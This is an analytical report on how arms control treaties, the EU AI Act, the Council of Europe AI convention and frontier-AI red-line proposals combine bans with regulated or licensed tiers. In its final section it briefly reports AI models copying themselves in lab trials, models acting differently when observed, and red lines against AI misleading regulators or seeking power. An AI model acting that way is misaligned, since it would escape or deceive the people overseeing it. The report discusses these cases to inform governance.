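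In 2019, members added four entries to Schedule 1, covering Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, with effect from June 2020. This was the first change to the lists since the treaty entered into force in 1997, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). It was slow to come, but further changes don't require unanimous agreement. If a state objects to one, the conference can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote. An amendment to the ban itself fails if any member votes against it, which also protects the ban from being weakened later.

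Listing a chemical does not stop a determined government. Britain says Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent in August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect. It also says Russia very probably killed him in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin not listed in the schedules. The Convention's purpose-based definition of chemical weapons covers both poisons.

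The convention therefore suggests that neither a regulated tier nor consensus has to weaken a prohibition, since it kept its ban on making and possessing chemical weapons with both. But the largest holders had already decided to give up most of their chemical weapons, an advantage that negotiators in the autonomous weapons talks lack.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons with a similar purpose-based test, but it has no inspectors and no declaration thresholds for industry. It had 173 parties in 2015, compared with 192 for the chemical treaty and 191 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*, and now has close to 190. A ban can evidently attract almost every state without a regulated tier. The chemical treaty reached that level faster, perhaps because of its trade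 restrictions or because OPCW staff urge the remaining governments individually to join.

Membership of the biological treaty has been less reassuring, since the Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' confidential information. Negotiators of the chemical treaty had dealt with the same fear, but inspection was part of that deal from the start. Members of the biological treaty already had the ban, so those who disliked inspection could refuse it and still keep the ban.

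The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 links a prohibition to a benefit more openly. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get a recognised right to nuclear energy and a promise of cooperation in developing it. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 may keep them for now but must negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018) cites North Korea's departure as a rare case of a state leaving an arms control treaty. All four have nuclear weapons. Civilian benefits may have helped persuade undecided states not to acquire the bomb, but did not dissuade states determined to have it.

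The 2017 nuclear ban treaty removes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five nuclear-armed states. A conference adopted it by majority, with 122 votes in favor, and more than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states refused it because they want to keep their weapons. Their refusal wasn't due to a lack of regulated civilian use, since the treaty leaves civilian nuclear energy legal and requires members to keep their existing inspections.

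Across these four treaties, a state's wish to keep the weapon is a much better predictor of whether it will join than the presence of a second, regulated tier. The regulated tier affects the value of membership more than it affects who joins, because it lets members check on one another, and trade benefits can make those checks tolerable to industry. The failure of 2001 also suggests that leaving inspection for later is risky. If governments agreed on AI red lines first and postponed the checks, they might find that some members were content with the prohibitions alone.

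## The European Union's AI Act: banned practices and regulated systems

The European Union planned regulation first and added bans later. In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a White Paper that proposed requirements for high-risk AI but no list of bans. Its formal proposal of April 2021 kept the requirements and added four bans. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, informally agreed on a compromise on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

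The realistic alternative to two tiers was therefore regulation without bans. An EU regulation binds all 27 member states, including any that vote against it, so the number of states bound by the Act doesn't measure support for it. Comparing the successive drafts does show which tier was weakened more when governments and companies objected.

### The bans and the duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) originally contained eight bans. Two cover AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The others cover:

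- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- reading people's emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places

Some of these bans have exceptions. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. An academic chapter, *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), therefore divides the bans into absolute and relative ones.

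The regulated tier covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers must assess and reduce risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance and register the system, without needing a licence or prior approval from an authority.

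General-purpose models have separate rules. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold but does not need permission to release the model.

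### Live facial recognition

The hardest bargaining over the bans concerned facial recognition that identifies people in public as they walk past a camera.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use the ban covers | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exception for finding victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
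| Exception for preventing attacks | Imminent threats to life or safety, and terrorist attacks | None | Imminent threats to life or safety, and genuine terrorist threats |
| Exception for finding suspects | 32 types of offence, with maximum sentences of at least 3 years | None | 16 types of offence, with maximum sentences of at least 4 years |

Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* describes the December 2023 deal as a departure from the Parliament's full ban. Governments got all three kinds of exception back, but the final ban is still somewhat stricter than the one the Commission first proposed, because the list of offences is half as long. Governments also did not get the exception for protecting critical infrastructure that the Council had wanted in 2022.

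Police who use an exception normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. They may search only for specific people, within limits of time and place. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, so a government that prefers a full ban can keep one. States that were reluctant to accept a full ban therefore got exceptions without imposing them on the others, and a treaty could use the same arrangement.

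The ban covers only use, so companies may still develop and sell live facial recognition, subject to the high-risk rules. Older opt-outs from EU policing policy also leave Denmark and Ireland partly outside the police provisions.

### Practices that moved from the bans to the regulated tier

The final Act narrowed several other bans from the Parliament's 2023 position. In most cases, the high-risk rules apply to the uses that are no longer banned.

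| Practice | Parliament's proposed ban | Final ban | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | All use, unless a court authorised a search linked to a serious crime | None in the list of bans | Police must request authorisation within 48 hours and may not search indiscriminately |
| Emotion recognition | Police, borders, workplaces and education | Workplaces and education | Other uses, including by police and at borders |
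| Predicting crime | Predictions from profiling, location or past offences | Predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits | Predictions about a person that also use other evidence |

This is the best evidence so far that a regulated tier can cover practices that negotiators remove from a ban. But software that predicts crime in a neighbourhood, rather than by a particular person, seems to fall outside both tiers. The high-risk list may also have made it easier for the Parliament to give way, since its members could tell voters that the police would still face rules.

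### A filter for high-risk systems

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system on the list of sensitive uses as high-risk. Governments and companies objected that this would burden trivial software, and the final Act lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk after all. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
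- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

Software that finds duplicate job applications could be exempt from the high-risk category, but software that ranks the applicants could not. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

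The filter relies heavily on the provider's honesty. Parliament wanted providers to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. Under the final text, the provider documents its own assessment, registers the system in a public database and can then sell it.

The Commission can loosen the filter without a new law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page lets it add or change conditions if reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The same article required the Commission to publish guidance, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared only in May.

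### The objection to rules for foundation models

The 2021 proposal set no specific duties for foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many tasks. The Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT made these models famous. By that autumn, negotiators were moving towards stricter rules for the more powerful ones.

France, Germany and Italy then turned against binding rules under pressure from their own AI companies, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an account of the talks by the law firm Taylor Wessing. At a Council working group on 9 November, opposition to any regulation of foundation models was so strong that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, 2023). A paper from the three governments called for codes of conduct with no initial sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for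 ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the rules would have bound only the companies that signed up.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the final duties are binding. They may have won some concessions on enforcement. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The duties also applied for a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. This delay resembles the governments' request for no initial sanctions, although it may have had other causes.

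The delay affected the Commission's dealings with Anthropic. By May 2026 the Commission had met the company several times about Mythos, a model that Anthropic feared could help hackers, but had not gained access to it, according to AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began that August.

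### The amending law of 2026

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before most high-risk duties were due, and became enforceable in August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The start date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and the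 Council insisted on fixed dates. They chose the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal.

For some systems, the postponement amounts to a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that launches a recruitment tool in June 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the original timetable, but now it can keep selling the same design indefinitely without complying. The bans have no exemption for older systems.

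Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design never changes. This deadline affects the practices that negotiators moved out of the bans in 2023. For example, a police force that already analyses recorded footage with facial recognition may not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties until then, seven years after the Parliament voted to ban most such use. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

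Most of the duties survived on paper. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Laura Caroli (2026), who helped negotiate the original Act as a parliamentary adviser, concludes that the core requirements are substantively unchanged. Although Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates, he also calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought time. Companies that use the filter must still register, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. The law also gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers, including daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover.

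The same law added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, one on AI that generates intimate imagery of real people without their consent and one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Parliament and governments took up the issue after Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced sexual deepfakes in millions of cases, according to Caroli. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

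Both bans are narrower than their names suggest. A provider breaks them if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator with good filters stays legal even if a determined user occasionally gets around them, provided the company corrects the misuse it learns about. "This is not a strict prohibition," an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority said in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026). In practice, much of each ban is a duty to install safeguards. Red lines on the behaviour of frontier models would probably need a similar test.

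### Was the regulated tier easier to weaken?

Between 2021 and 2024, the number of banned practices doubled and general-purpose models came under binding duties. In 2026, legislators delayed the duties for high-risk systems but raised the number of bans to ten.

This is partly because high-risk duties take more preparation than most bans. They depend on standards, trained inspectors and national authorities, and when those are late, a government can call for postponement without opposing the rules. A company can stop scraping images of faces without a technical standard, so legislators had no comparable excuse to delay that ban.

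Cost probably matters more. High-risk duties affect makers of medical devices, toys and recruitment software across Europe, which lobbied hard. Caroli reports that the Parliament's negotiators wanted to exempt all twelve regulated product sectors and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed for this. Only machinery was exempted, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Few established European companies sell apps that undress people in photographs, so no comparably powerful industry opposed the new bans.

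Governments did want to use live facial recognition, and they obtained exceptions to that ban, as the history of lasers and landmines would suggest. The European bans may also have escaped pressure because nobody was enforcing them. Soares found in June 2026 that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the new ban on intimate imagery. A few large fines could make companies much more interested in having the bans rewritten.

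Some evidence suggests a trade between the tiers. According to Caroli, the Parliament's left wing used its political influence on the ban on intimate imagery and left the right free to pursue relief for industry. The left expected governments to block the largest exemptions, and was nearly wrong. If her account is right, legislators gave up some regulation to get a ban, the reverse of the trade that critics of two-tier agreements fear. But Soares describes the ban as one of the most widely supported measures in the package, so it might have passed without any concession.

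### Differences from a treaty negotiation

Voting rules made it harder for a few governments to block the Act. The Council can pass such a law with the support of 15 of the 27 states if they represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent, so in 2023 they needed one more state to stop the Act. They were strong enough to win concessions but, unlike Russia in Geneva, could not block the rules alone. EU governments still seek broad agreement, and the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the final text in February 2024.

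Member states also share a market and a court. A company that meets the Act's requirements can sell throughout the EU under one set of rules instead of 27, which gives industry and governments a reason to accept a regulated tier. Foreign developers have to comply if they want European customers. The Court of Justice can review the AI Office's decisions and cancel or increase its fines. A global treaty on frontier AI would start without a shared market or court, and a promise of market access would be worth much less to a government that could refuse to join.

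The Act also does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the subject that caused most of the refusals over weapons. DLA Piper (2025) notes that these exclusions also apply to the bans. An intelligence agency that uses live facial recognition solely for national security therefore needs none of the three exceptions that the police have to rely on. The 2021 proposal had excluded only military purposes, and governments obtained the defence and national security exclusions during the negotiations.

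## The Council of Europe's AI convention: wider membership without listed bans

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, removed the bans from its two-tier draft treaty on AI, whereas the EU began with regulation and added bans. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Its history helps to show whether states that dislike prohibitions will join an agreement that only regulates.

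### How the bans disappeared

The idea of bans came from a preparatory committee, whose 2020 feasibility study asked states to consider restricting risky applications and, "where essential, a ban or moratorium (red lines)", according to *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*. The committee's final proposals, adopted in December 2021 and set out in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), would have let states ban or suspend applications that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The committee highlighted some systems that use biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. It treated a ban as a last resort, when no equally effective measure was available.

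The chair of the committee that negotiated the treaty went further in June 2022, in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 13 required governments to be able to impose bans, and Article 14 added three of its own:

- Public authorities could not use biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions.
- Nobody could use social scoring to decide access to essential services if it led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages.
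- Public authorities could not use AI for any other purpose that was illegitimate and incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

The biometric ban was much broader than the one in the EU's AI Act. It had no exception for finding missing people or preventing terrorist attacks. Read literally, it might have covered automated passport gates.

The list of bans was dropped after about six months. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, contained no bans and only required each party to make a ban legally possible where its own authorities thought one appropriate and necessary.

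The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) is even weaker. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a country's police use software that infers suspects' emotions from video. The clause requires the government to consider a ban only if it judges the software incompatible with human rights, and even then it may choose another measure, such as stricter guidance. The January 2023 draft would have required some authority to have the power to ban the software, which the final clause does not clearly require.

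### The duties that remain

The convention kept the regulated tier as a set of general duties. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". They must ensure adequate transparency, including for identifying AI-generated content, and must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. They must also provide remedies for human rights violations, to the extent their existing international obligations require.

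If a city used software to decide who received housing benefit, and the decisions significantly affected people's rights, a rejected applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to an authority. The city would not need a licence for the software.

States can meet many of these duties with laws they already have. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. The phrase "adopt or maintain", which recurs throughout the treaty, lets a government rely on existing measures, which may include non-binding guidance and industry agreements. By Downs and colleagues' definition of depth, the convention is shallow for any state with reasonable laws on privacy and discrimination.

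Several of the convention's duties were weakened after the first draft in 2022. That draft required developers and users of risky systems to take "all necessary" preventive measures. Sweden asked why the text did not say "sufficient" instead, and the January 2023 draft used that word. The final text only requires parties to seek to ensure that harms are "adequately addressed". An explicit right to human review of AI decisions remained in the January 2023 draft but was later dropped.

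Negotiators also removed the detailed method for assessing risks from the treaty. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group that attended as an observer, describes this decision in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Slovakia warned at the meeting that requiring companies to use the method could lead to "lower uptake", though it is unclear whether this meant uptake of the treaty or of AI.

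As in Geneva, both tiers lost content, so there is little sign that opponents of the bans accepted stronger regulation in return.

### Companies, national security and research

The final text also leaves out, or makes optional, much that the early drafts covered.

| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bans | Three | None | None |
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
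| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| National security | No general exclusion | No general exclusion | Parties may exclude it |
| Systems not yet available for use | No general exclusion | No general exclusion | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with rights |

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must declare how it will address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend that declaration later. The treaty does not specify what those measures must contain, but a government cannot use them to escape its existing human rights obligations.

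Only three signatories have made this declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will do so mainly through the AI Act. The other signatories can wait until they ratify the treaty to make their declarations.

The convention had to exclude national defence because the Council's statute puts defence outside its work. Excluding national security was optional, and the preparatory committee had left that question open in 2021. Under the final text, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law.

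The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI. A developer could train and test a model for months before the treaty applied to it, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments would still have to exchange relevant information about research risks, as appropriate.

### Who has signed

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention. Five of the states are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other 15 are members of the Council of Europe but not of the EU, and include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

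The Council had wanted a treaty with global reach since at least 2021, when the preparatory committee recommended drafting it so that states outside Europe could join. The committee cited the Council's cybercrime convention, which then had 66 parties, as a precedent. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the AI convention, but six of them (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have not signed it. China and India did not take part in the negotiations.

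### Did dropping the bans bring in the non-European states?

Japan provides the clearest evidence that removing the listed bans helped. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called both articles on bans "too ambitious" and doubted that governments could implement them. It signed in February 2025, after the bans were removed. But Japan made the same objection to eleven other paragraphs, on subjects such as liability, safety, human review and supervisory authorities. It was resisting a demanding treaty in general, so removing the bans alone might not have satisfied it.

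European governments had doubts too. Malta complained that the draft banned the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself, and Sweden asked why the chair had picked these particular practices. Türkiye wanted more detail on bans, and it is one of the few Council members outside the EU that have not signed the final treaty. Microsoft argued that police should be able to use facial recognition under strict legal safeguards, which would have moved this use from the prohibited tier to the regulated one.

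The EU may have had the strongest reason to want the list removed. Its governments were still negotiating the AI Act in 2022, and a treaty ban on biometrics would have conflicted with the police exceptions many of them wanted. Global Partners Digital (2022), a digital rights group, reports that the European Commission unexpectedly asked in September for more time to align the treaty with the Act, which effectively stopped EU members from negotiating individually. ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a ban on some uses was still possible at the September meeting, but delegates had not decided how it would work. The list was gone from the next published draft. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but the bans may have been dropped to suit the EU rather than to attract the United States.

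The American position on the bans is harder to establish. The 2022 compilation contains no comments from the United States. The United States also proposed moving the drafting into a closed group of potential parties, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. ICC reports that the minutes recorded the proposal as approved, although the committee had not formally agreed to it. Slovenia and Austria seemed open to involving outside groups in January 2023, but the committee kept the closed format after the United Kingdom and the EU recommended it.

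Civil society groups saw this as a concession to win an American signature. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public and pressured the Council's secretariat, which wanted the US to sign. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* that non-member states seem to have played a decisive role in the negotiations from the start. Both groups wanted a stronger treaty, and the central claim about pressure rests on anonymous sources.

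There is more evidence of American resistance to rules for companies. Statewatch noticed that the British comments, unlike those of several other delegations, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector, and thought this matched the American position. (It also wrote that the first draft covered only the public sector, which is wrong, since Article 4 applied to public and private actors alike.)

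The order of the changes supports the view that the treatment of companies and national security mattered more to the United States than the bans. Negotiators had dropped the list of bans by January 2023, but that draft still covered private companies and had no general exclusion for national security. If the bans had been the main obstacle for the United States, negotiators would have had less need to make concessions on these two points later. The private-sector option was also valuable to a country with most of the largest AI companies, whereas two of the three bans applied only to public authorities.

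The two later concessions are harder to separate from each other. A national security exclusion would also have made the bans easier to accept, because intelligence agencies could have kept using biometrics. Some governments might therefore have signed a treaty with both that exclusion and a short list of bans, but no published draft combined them.

The United States took part in the negotiations only as an observer and had no veto over the treaty's adoption. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, adopted the treaty in May 2024. The United States had influence because other governments wanted it to join. Majority voting may therefore do little to protect a prohibition if the majority cares more about attracting a reluctant state than about keeping the prohibition.

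### Signatures without ratifications

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no individual state had done so by 23 October. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The 2022 draft required six, at least four of them from members. Even with the lower threshold, the convention is not yet in force.

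Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratifying it. But a signatory to the AI convention does not yet have to provide remedies, assess the need for bans or report on what it has done.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without having to change their laws at once. Portfolio suggests some governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would follow entry into force, since it could interpret the treaty and gradually develop shared expectations.

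Slow parliamentary procedures are a more ordinary explanation. The cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, but it later attracted dozens of parties. By October 2026 the AI convention had been open for signature for just over two years, so it is too early to call it a failure.

For now, though, the wider membership consists only of signatures. The EU, which already has its own bans, is the convention's only party, and none of the five non-European signatories is yet bound by the duties that remained after the bans were removed.

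## How frontier AI red lines could be combined with licensing

The Council of Europe's convention no longer lists any prohibitions, so anyone looking for an international ban on dangerous frontier AI has to turn to proposals from scientists and campaigners. Most of these proposals already include some regulation, usually to enforce the bans.

### Where the proposals put regulation

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, urging governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In late November 2026, the UN secretary-general was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*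 (2026).

The call itself has no regulated tier. Its organisers want scientists and diplomats to write the list of prohibitions, but they give examples, including AI control of nuclear launches, systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and systems that replicate without human authorisation. They mention licensing only when explaining who would enforce the red lines. National authorities would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate could verify compliance.

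The organisers then held six workshops in five countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a more detailed licensing idea that came out of one of them, held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Under this idea, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license independent certifiers to check that developers stay within them. A developer that failed the check could lose its licence to operate.

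The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had given regulation a larger role in 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, has five red lines. No AI system should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance
- increase its own power unduly
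- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, and a state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the model is trained further or deployed. Such an approval requirement would be licensing, although the statement does not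 use the word.

### Three training runs under a draft treaty

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

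| Training run | Calculations | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory uses 16 H100 chips for three days | About 4 × 10²¹ | No report or approval needed |
| A company uses 1,000 H100 chips for three and a half days | About 3 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| A developer repeats the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The small laboratory's 16 Nvidia chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft lets no one keep more than 16 chips together outside a monitored facility. A laboratory would need about two years to reach the banned level with that many.

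Before the run starts, the company in the second row must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The company may use only training methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body can pause the run.

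If the same company used 3 × 10²³ calculations to improve an existing model, the ban would apply, because the limit for further training is only 10²³. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and anyone could download many of them. These models cannot be recalled under the draft, so the lower limit is meant to stop people from making large improvements to them.

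DeepSeek-V3 was close to the state of the art in August 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Their ban therefore starts below the level of models that companies were already selling. Its threshold is a tenth of the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs extra safety duties.

### Why most red lines leave little to trade

Most AI red lines are already narrow, so licensing would add burdens instead of replacing part of a wider ban. For example, a ban on AI control of nuclear launches places no burden on a developer of office software, but a licensing system could require that developer to test its model, open its records and wait for permission. Licensing would also leave the ban just as strict for a government that disliked it.

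The superintelligence draft is different because its ban covers the main business of the leading AI companies. A reluctant government could ask to raise the limit to 10²⁵ and have inspectors approve training runs between the old and new limits. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run would then require approval instead of being illegal. States made a similar concession in Geneva when they moved from a full ban to two tiers.

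Scher and colleagues chose such a wide ban because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning something in advance, but consider its wording too weak, because a ban on systems "specifically designed" to be superintelligent would not cover one that a company built by accident. The same unpredictability would make it risky to raise the limit to win over a government. They also acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, so it is unclear whether a higher limit would persuade either of them.

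Some red lines that seem narrow become broad if developers have to prove that their systems will not cross them. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported, in a paper that had not been peer-reviewed, that a Meta model made working copies of itself in five of ten trials and an Alibaba model in nine of ten, according to BGR, a technology news site. If a ban covered every system capable of replication, both models would be illegal, even if they had never copied themselves outside a laboratory. Licensing could then let their developers sell the models with safeguards that an authority had checked. Whether licensing helps or hinders developers therefore depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, which the short lists of red lines usually leave out.

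### The case for pairing and the main objections

**Licensing can help regulators detect a violation before it happens.** If a treaty only bans self-replication, regulators may not learn about a breach until a model has spread. If developers need permission first, regulators can see test results while the model is still on the company's computers. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a related argument for licensing in the United States. Insurance and lawsuits work when a company can pay for the damage afterwards, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

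Tests may miss the behaviour that matters. The Future Society reports that participants in the London workshop said advanced models had already been seen acting differently under observation. IDAIS concedes that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. Computing power is easier to measure but is a poor guide to danger, especially as training becomes more efficient. A licensing authority would still know more than it would under a ban alone. It could be fairly confident that it knew about the largest training runs, but much less confident that it knew which models were close to a red line.

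**Licensing can reassure governments about their rivals only if foreigners take part.** The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American agency's approval of an American model. The superintelligence draft addresses this by including both American and Chinese inspectors.

This would expose trade secrets and possibly military ones. To limit the damage, the draft requires supervision of the inspectors' access to data and forbids them to take storage devices away, but an expert who has read a rival's training code can remember the important parts. Chemical inspectors have an easier job, because they can test for a banned substance without learning the whole process for making a legal one. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. The inspectors' veto is another problem, because if the American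 inspector refused a Chinese run for commercial reasons, the Chinese inspector could refuse an American one in return.

For now, the inspections that most reassure a rival also reveal the most confidential information, though better technology might eventually ease this conflict. IDAIS wants governments and philanthropists to fund methods of checking developers' claims without revealing confidential data. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could be monitored remotely and securely enough for this purpose.

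**Licensing can preserve lawful uses, which is a good reason to pair it with a wide ban.** The superintelligence draft, for example, allows the treaty's technical body to approve larger runs for medical technology and self-driving cars. This reason is weak when the ban is narrow, because developers can already do everything the ban leaves out, though they might still value certainty about what is legal or access to foreign markets. In Beijing, the scientists proposed requiring countries to meet global standards to get market access, and in Venice they proposed that countries recognise each other's safety frameworks.

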